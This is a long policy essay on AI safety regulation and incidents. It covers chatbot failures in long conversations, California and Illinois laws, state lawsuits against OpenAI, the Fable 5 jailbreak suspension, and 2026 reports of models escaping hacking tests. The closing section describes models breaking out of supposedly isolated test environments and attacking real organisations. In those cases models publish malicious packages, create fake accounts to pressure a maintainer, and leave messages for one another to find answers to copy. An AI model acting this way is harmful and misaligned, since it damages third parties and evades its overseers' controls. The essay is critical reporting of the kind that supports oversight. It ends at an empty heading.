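A person in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours or return to it for months. Even if the chance that any one reply is bad stays the same, the chance of getting at least one bad reply grows with the number of replies. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being bad, a conversation with 200 independent replies has an 18% chance of including at least one bad reply.

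Real conversations can be worse than this, because the replies aren't independent. Each reply depends on the earlier exchange, so agreeing with a false belief once can make the model more likely to agree again. Warning signs may also be spread over many messages, none of them alarming alone. A test that sends one question and grades one answer can't detect either problem.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. In October it announced that its latest models had stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations, without defining reliability in the announcement. The figure could mean that 95% of whole conversations were free of failures, which would be a fairly strong result on hard cases. It could also mean that 95% of individual replies were acceptable,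 in which case a conversation with 20 independent replies would have a 64% chance of at least one failure.

In a separate post, OpenAI called recognising risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, had already worked with a Stanford laboratory to assess four leading chatbots. Their November 2025 assessment found that the chatbots handled brief, explicit exchanges about suicide better than long conversations in which the signs built up gradually. The group gave a risk rating, which can't be compared directly with OpenAI's percentages.

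### The two California bills of 2025

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in September 2025, before OpenAI published its figures. Both concerned chatbots that simulate a continuing human relationship, a category that could include general-purpose products such as ChatGPT.

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thinking. The companies must also tell minors that they are talking to a machine, remind them to take breaks, and keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for them. In a letter to colleagues published by the California Senate (2025), Padilla wrote that OpenAI's "self-imposed safety regulations" had failed to prevent tragedies.

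AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went further. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18 unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of listed harms, such as encouraging self-harm or offering therapy without professional supervision. Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and its coalition told legislators that its own testing showed that chatbots easily produced dangerous advice. The passage in the legislature's analysis doesn't give the number of prompts or the failure rate, so on its own it is as weak as evidence as a company's unexplained assurance.

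Industry groups opposed AB 1064, and KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists did too. CCIA, a technology trade association, and its allies asked Newsom to veto the bill in a letter, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025). They argued that its definitions were vague and that it would restrict teenagers' freedom to receive information. They didn't argue that existing chatbots were safe for children.

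They did claim that the bill could, in the worst case, cost California between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue. They took forecasts that AI would raise economic output by 1% to 15% and applied those percentages to the state's tax revenue of about $266 billion. The calculation assumes that a bill on children's chatbots would cause California to lose the whole gain, and the letter offers little evidence for that.

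On 13 October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message he wrote that AB 1064 might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of chatbots. The industry groups had made the same argument to the legislature. Newsom did not cite any company's safeguards or test results and relied instead on the duties in SB 243. The public record therefore doesn't show that company assurances about safety influenced the veto, although lobbying was heavy and the governor may have heard such assurances in private.

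OpenAI's figures, published two weeks later, lend some support to Newsom's concern. The updated model still gave unacceptable replies in 9% of the hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. Many of those replies may not have encouraged harm, but a company with such results would struggle to claim that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of encouraging it. Passing any number of tests would not prove that claim either. A legislator could have addressed this problem by setting a maximum failure rate, or by requiring reasonable precautions and an audit.

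Less than 24 hours after the veto, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, according to the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could safely relax most restrictions. OpenAI published its supporting figures 13 days later.

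### How the companies shaped Adam's Law

Common Sense Media tried to put stricter rules to voters, and in December 2025 OpenAI proposed a rival ballot measure modelled on SB 243. CalMatters (2026) reported that critics called OpenAI's move manipulative. In January the two organisations merged their proposals (Common Sense Media, 2026). The nonprofit has therefore campaigned alongside a company whose products it has tested. Readers should know this, though it doesn't discredit the tests.

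In the legislature, Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote a new bill, SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law, named after Adam Raine, limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies can be liable if they don't take reasonable measures against harmful replies.

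From July 2027, companies must also assess risks to minors before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and undergo independent audits. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. California had dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 a year earlier, but this time OpenAI endorsed them.

The public will see less of the audits than earlier drafts would have allowed, according to bill summaries that CalMatters reproduces. One draft required auditors to send every report to the attorney general, who would publish an annual account of the findings. Under the final law, the attorney general can obtain a report only by requesting it "for cause" and must keep it confidential. The final summary also omits two earlier provisions, punitive damages and a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of specified harms to minors.

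Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all took part in the negotiations. OpenAI said its role was to educate lawmakers about how the models work. It told them that its product had no endless scroll and that most teenagers used it for specific projects. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* summarised a Politico report that Altman tried to reach Newsom shortly before a late amendment narrowed families' right to sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly that week, and nobody has shown that Altman caused the amendment.

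The record is clearer for Anthropic. Forlini reports that the company negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18, so a statement about protecting minors apparently did help a company win a concession. But the rule doesn't show that no minors use Claude, and checking would require an estimate of how many do. Elsewhere, other technology companies have tried to write state rules so that they exempt some key products, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026).

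### The states' lawsuits

Other states have gone to court. Kentucky sued Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, early in 2026, and Florida sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their own state courts.

Eight U.S. states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage users to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states accuse the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks adequately. They want changes to the product, civil penalties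 and damages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The first claim compares OpenAI with its competitors, so it could be true even if all the products were unsafe. Many of the protections are also recent, and the suits may concern harm that occurred before OpenAI introduced them.

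Because the states are suing under consumer-protection laws, a court may have to compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) makes the most direct accusation of this kind, alleging that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. Outside testers can't confirm or refute that by prompting a chatbot.

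In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. This could reveal the starting rate behind OpenAI's 65–80% reduction, its results for minors alone, and the share of teenagers its age estimates miss. Internal messages might also show when employees first raised concerns about long conversations, and whether managers rejected a safeguard because it would reduce use.

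Such evidence needs as much scrutiny as a company's own report. Lawyers will choose the documents that help their side, and one alarming message doesn't show how often a product fails. Courts can seal commercial secrets and users' conversations, and a settlement could end the cases before much becomes public. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety when the states sued.

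## Illinois: from a liability shield to compulsory audits

The states' lawsuits against OpenAI may reveal evidence the company has never published. Early in 2026, Illinois legislators considered a bill that would have blocked many lawsuits over the worst AI disasters if the developer had published certain safety documents. Five months later, the state instead enacted a law requiring annual outside audits of large frontier developers. OpenAI supported both bills.

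### The terms of SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), to give the bill its formal name, a developer could have escaped liability for a "critical harm" that its frontier model caused or materially enabled. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to come about in one of two ways:

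- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- through conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing power. California's SB 1047 had applied only to models that passed both thresholds.

A developer would have qualified for the shield if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. It also had to follow the protocol before releasing the model. The report had to summarise the developer's test results and what it had done about any risks. The developer could redact both documents to protect security and trade secrets.

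Developers could qualify with less work in several ways. A developer that already had a similar protocol could agree to be bound by the European Union's code of practice, or sign a testing agreement with a federal agency. It could skip the documents for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. Compliance with a similar law in another state also counted, so a company that obeyed California's SB 53 could probably have gained the Illinois shield without doing anything new.

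The shield mattered most in cases of negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. Recklessness is more serious and usually involves knowingly ignoring a substantial risk. Under SB 3444, a careless developer whose model helped someone kill 100 people with a chemical weapon could have escaped negligence claims that it could still have faced if 99 had died.

### What a published report proves

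Suppose three developers publish the same sentence: "We tested whether our model helps people make biological weapons and found no significant help." Developer A had specialists make 3,000 varied attempts. Developer B had its staff type in 30 obvious questions. Developer C ran no tests. If the attempts were independent and resembled real misuse, the 3/n rule would put A's failure rate below about 0.1% and B's below about 10%. C's sentence provides no evidence, but readers can't tell from the published sentence which developer ran which tests.

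A and B could both have qualified for the shield, because each developer wrote its own protocol and B's could have promised very little. C would have lost the shield if its protocol promised tests it hadn't run, but someone would have had to find out, and SB 3444 provided for no auditor or inspector. The bill explicitly banned false statements only in the certificate that a developer would file about a federal testing agreement. After a disaster, victims could have argued that a false report did not meet the bill's conditions, but by then it would have been too late to warn anyone.

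### How the shield would change incentives

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and would cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It lowers the expected damage by 0.5% of $5 billion, or $25 million, so it is worth buying. Whether the developer gains by buying it depends on how much of the damage it expects to pay for. If s is that share, Δp the reduction in the chance of disaster, D the damage and C the cost of the safeguard, the developer saves money only when:

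s × Δp × D > C

Here s must be above 80%. A liability shield pushes s towards zero, so spending $20 million would save the developer almost nothing in damages.

The actual effect would probably be smaller, because a company would also lose customers and perhaps its licence to operate after a disaster. Even without a shield, s may be well below 80%, because victims can struggle to prove what caused a disaster and a company can't pay out more than it has. Liability therefore protects only partly against catastrophe, which is a good reason to check developers before anything goes wrong.

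The recklessness condition could also have discouraged thorough testing, because a developer that found a serious danger and released the model anyway would have been easier to call reckless than one that never tested for it. The duty to follow a protocol would have only partly offset this, because the developer decided how much testing the protocol required.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quoted two law professors who criticised the standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when a highly dangerous activity causes harm, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called publication a "very weak requirement" in exchange for near-total protection. Weil has worked with legislators on bills that would increase developers' liability, but the text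 of SB 3444 supports the criticism.

### The case for the bill

An OpenAI spokesperson argued in April that SB 3444's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted uniform rules, which Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had sought in the 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The bill offered that kind of recognition and would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

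Uniform rules let a company write one good set of documents for several governments and spend more of its time on testing. Because the bill focused on severe risks, it would not have affected most lawsuits, including any by a family whose child had come to harm after talking to a chatbot. Illinois did not yet require frontier developers to publish safety plans, and the bill would have given them a reason to do so.

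But a state can have all of this without a liability shield. SB 53 requires similar documents and gives no immunity in return. OpenAI released several frontier models in 2026 without this protection, which weakens a better argument for the shield, that fear of ruinous lawsuits keeps useful models off the market.

### OpenAI and Anthropic change sides, or don't

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called OpenAI's support a notable shift, because the company had until then mostly defended itself against restrictive bills. OpenAI may have done more than support the bill, since Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that the sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

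Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who heads the company's state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That phrase overstates the protection the bill offered, because developers would have remained liable for reckless conduct and for smaller disasters. Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports and would have made developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child.

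In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Niedermeyer wrote that OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach and to "harmonization with emerging national standards". Some people had taken the company's earlier silence on the shield as an endorsement.

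The explanation is hard to reconcile with how the bill worked. SB 3444 required publication only as a condition of the liability shield, so without the shield a developer could have ignored the rest of the bill without penalty. OpenAI may have supported the bill as a starting point for negotiation, and its spokesperson told Transformer that getting legislation right was an iterative process. Even so, a company that testifies for a bill should expect legislators to assume it supports the bill's main provision.

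The liability shield bill did not advance further that spring. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

By then OpenAI had endorsed SB 315, which had begun as SB 3261, the bill Anthropic preferred. *Intelligence as a Utility*, an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter, presented SB 315 as a further step towards a national framework. After the bill became law, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) used "reverse federalism" to mean states agreeing on rules that later shape a national standard. OpenAI still wanted uniform rules, but its position on liability had changed, at least in public.

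### What SB 315 requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and went further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits. New York's bill originally required audits too, but Transformer reports that legislators removed the requirement because of industry opposition.

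The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The computing threshold may leave out important models. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less computing power than this.

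From 1 January 2028, each covered developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets danger thresholds, secures model weights and manages risks from its own internal use of models. The auditor's report must include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and reports
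- any material departures from it, the reasons for them, and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the rules
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor saw
- the names of the people involved and any conflicts of interest

Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result, though it still chooses and pays the auditor.

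The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't expressly mention testing the model itself, so an auditor who wanted to run tests would have to argue that they were necessary to check compliance.

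The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, whereas California's law on companion chatbots keeps audit reports confidential. But Illinois officials also receive a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. The act exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected the state to obtain some.

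A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a banned false statement can be fined up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state attorney general can enforce the act. The act gives victims no new right to sue over violations, but it preserves their existing rights and remedies, which SB 3444 would have reduced.

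### Auditing compliance and auditing safety

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits as "examining model risks and mitigations". The act is narrower than that, since it asks for an audit of compliance. An auditor may have to read a company's risk assessments to confirm that they exist and follow the framework, without deciding whether they are right. These examples show the difference:

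| Promise in a framework | What a compliance auditor asks | What a safety auditor would also ask |
|---|---|---|
| Test each new model for help with biological weapons | Did the company run the tests before release? | Would the tests have caught a dangerous model? |
| Filter dangerous requests | Was the filter running? | How often do skilled attackers get past it? |
| Have senior managers review the results | Did they meet and record a decision? | Did the evidence justify the decision? |
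| Limit access to model weights | Did staff follow the access rules? | Could a capable thief still take the weights? |

A company with a weak framework can therefore pass. Suppose one developer promises to "apply appropriate filters", and its filters stop 80% of dangerous requests. A second promises to stop 99.9% and stops 99.5%. The auditor might find nothing wrong at the first and a material departure at the second, although the second is much safer. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, as many already did in the frameworks that SaferAI scored. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) likewise describes the audits as confirming that companies comply "with their own standards".

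The act offers some protection against empty frameworks, because a framework that skipped any of the ten subjects would not comply. The audited section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. On a literal reading, the auditor should therefore compare the company's public statements about such risks with its internal records. A developer that called its model safe when its own tests suggested otherwise could then fail the audit, even if its framework was vague.

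In California, a compliance audit could have established whether OpenAI ever assigned the risk tiers missing from its recent system cards, but not how much autonomy would have made GPT-5.3-Codex dangerous, because OpenAI had set no threshold.

There is a decent argument for starting with compliance, because there is no agreed standard for an adequate framework. An auditor who judged adequacy would partly be giving a personal opinion, and a company could choose an auditor whose opinion suited it. But if audits check only compliance, companies may present a clean audit to legislators as proof that their models are safe.

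### The trade groups' objections

In its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), the technology trade association NetChoice called the audit requirement impossible to meet. It argued that frontier safety has no recognised auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods, and that companies could be fined for failing to buy a service that doesn't exist. It asked legislators to drop the requirement or first study whether anyone could perform the audits.

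The shortage is real, but NetChoice was wrong that the bill contained no standards for what audits should assess, because it lists what the report must cover. Much of the work, such as comparing a promise with a company's records, resembles auditing in other industries. The 2028 start also gives auditors about 18 months from the signing to prepare. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" is still a weak point, because competent auditors could reasonably disagree about how much evidence it requires.

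NetChoice also objected to vague terms. The act contains the phrase "meaningful human oversight", which could cause disputes. But the version that became law does not include the ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", which NetChoice attacked at length, or the child safety provisions it criticised.

Its economic argument was that audits would take money from research, scare off investors, hurt startups and drive developers out of Illinois. The testimony gave no estimate of what an audit would cost. A startup with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from the audits unless it belongs to a larger group. Moving a laboratory to another state would not exempt a company from the law if it still offered its models in Illinois.

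Supporters also made some loose arguments. The Daily Herald reported that at the signing, the bill's House sponsor, Representative Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, where governments had built safeguards so that people could trust the technology. The comparison supports regulation in general but gives no reason to think that this kind of audit will prevent a disaster. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that backed the bill from the beginning, called it "a big advance for AI safety". The size of the advance will depend largely on what companies put in the frameworks that auditors start checking in 2028. Before then, Illinois could still commission the study that NetChoice asked for and use it to write the missing standards.

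## Hacking by frontier models: the Claude Fable 5 suspension and the 2026 incidents

Developers covered by the Illinois law have until 2028 to hire their first auditors. In June 2026, federal officials took about a day to decide that Claude Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave on the market, and they had no independent audit to consult. Weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing the models' hacking abilities.

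### The case for releasing Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. It hoped to offer similar models to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June Anthropic announced that its safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release" and released one underlying model under two names. The public got Fable 5, whose safeguards route many requests about hacking to a weaker model, and Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which lacks some of those safeguards.

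Anthropic's main evidence came from attempts to find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, while a narrow one unlocks only a few. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* summarised the results in the system card:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns on simple tasks, with restarts | 5.4% success, against 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
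| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Unnamed outside partner | Single harmful requests, using 30 publicly known techniques | No harmful answers |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two days | A jailbreak for single requests within hours, later extended to some multi-step actions, but no complete long attack |

The safeguards failed in two of the bug bounty's 100,000 attempts, or one in 50,000, yet a skilled government team found a jailbreak within hours. The rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time it took to find the jailbreak did not measure how strong the safeguards were.

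Together, the tests are good evidence that Fable 5 was much harder to misuse than earlier Claude models, but weaker evidence that its safeguards would reliably prevent misuse. Anthropic conceded that it probably could not rule out universal jailbreaks, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they did much damage. This approach depends on how quickly Anthropic detects an attack, and the launch announcement gave no figure for detection time.

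### The suspension order

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

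At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models.

Accounts of that day conflict. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

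It is also unclear what the government had agreed to before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that officials had known about the release and had not objected. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Approval would be a much stronger endorsement than not objecting, and both accounts came from people close to Anthropic.

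### What each side published

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Reporters who saw the letter described it differently. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times (2026), said that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models. Both reports may be right if Lutnick named the danger without giving evidence that the jailbreak made it likely.

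The legal basis was uncertain too. Customers use these models remotely, and export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the technique had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

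Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company disclosed that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

If that is accurate, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But a task that every model can do can't show whether the jailbreak also unlocked abilities that only a Mythos-class model has. That would require testing the jailbreak on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic said the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, but it did not publish such a test. Fortune (2026) reported that officials maintained the jailbreak did unlock dangerous abilities. One official later told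 Axios that the government had run its own tests, but Axios reported no results.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report before the controls ended. Anthropic had shared it with her, and she said the company was not paying her, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that Fable 5 refused to review flawed code for security problems but agreed to repair it. Researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts for testing the repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work.

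More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report. The letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models, but it adds little evidence about whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking which technical evaluations supported the order, who had carried them out, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The answers would have let outsiders start checking the government's claim of danger.

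### How the suspension ended

The government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). In a letter that day, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and found that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to DW.

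Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. That figure covers one known technique and is little evidence of how well the filter would block new ones. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had argued that the behaviour couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that Anthropic couldn't block it, but right that blocking it would have a downside.

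The two sides also described the government testers' findings differently. Anthropic wrote that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". But according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found the company's first changes inadequate and demanded more. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. Anthropic and the official described CAISI's conclusions but didn't give its results.

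CAISI was not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Hatheway (2026) had pointed out a month earlier, in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, that CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The UK institute had no part in the dispute, but its short test before the launch couldn't settle it.

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, wrote in the Washington Examiner that there was "no neutral way to settle" the dispute (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, 2026). She has a stake in the argument because she helped develop a proposal for licensed private verifiers, but the record supports her point. The government may have had good secret evidence, and Anthropic's comparison may have been sound, but no neutral body had the access and authority to check either.

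The order also affected other companies. OpenAI initially limited access to three GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials, though it said such reviews should not become the long-term default.

### Tests that were supposed to be isolated

To measure how dangerous a model could be, companies often test its hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The test's safety then depends largely on keeping the model away from real systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its hacking tests ran in "a highly isolated environment", and disclosed in the same post that models had escaped from it and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

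| Incident | What testers assumed | What happened | Who discovered or reported it | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | The models could reach only an internal service for installing software | They reached the internet, entered Hugging Face's systems and took limited private data | Hugging Face detected it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public of its role on 21 July, ten days after its models first ran code there |
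| Anthropic, from April | The models had no internet access | Three models entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, in a review in late July | Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, about three to four months after the earliest incidents, and told the public on 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute, July | The testers deliberately allowed internet access | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against a real software project | The institute reported it | The institute told the public on 4 August |

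OpenAI had earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May, eight weeks before the company described its tests as highly isolated. An internal team noticed such activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't grasp what it meant. They had the affected service rebuilt and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. The public learned of the first escape three months after it happened, when OpenAI published this account on 26 August.

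The design of the test contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet some agents kept trying increasingly extreme methods. They left messages for one another on the internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. The agents were looking for answers to copy, but the attack did not raise their scores.

Anthropic's models didn't have to break out. Through a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran the test environment, a connection to the internet was open while the instructions told the models there was none. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company described how each model behaved:

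- Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack even after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Its reasoning had considered whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it was a simulation.
- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, but stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real.

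The most recent model behaved best. Anthropic treated this as a hopeful sign but warned against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. The models also faced different scenarios, which may partly explain the improvement.

These incidents were rare enough for ordinary checks to miss. Anthropic found six runs involving break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any. Anthropic's automated search also missed a fourth incident, which the company disclosed on 9 September. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That result is reassuring only if the wider search could detect cases like the one the first search missed.

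In the UK institute's test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when the scenario was replayed and it was told that the target was a real, unrelated person. This weakens the suggestion that models attack real systems only because they mistake them for simulations. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which can change how a model behaves.

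Other cases soon came to light. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, and Google confirmed similar cases in September. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government was not told until September. How much OpenAI is to blame for the delay depends on when it discovered the breach. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

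Some testers had reason to doubt the isolation of their test environments before the summer. In April the UK AISI reported an experiment in which it put an open-source agent inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the institute's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. It didn't break into anything, but the experiment showed that a sandbox can reveal more than its designers intend.

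### What outsiders have confirmed

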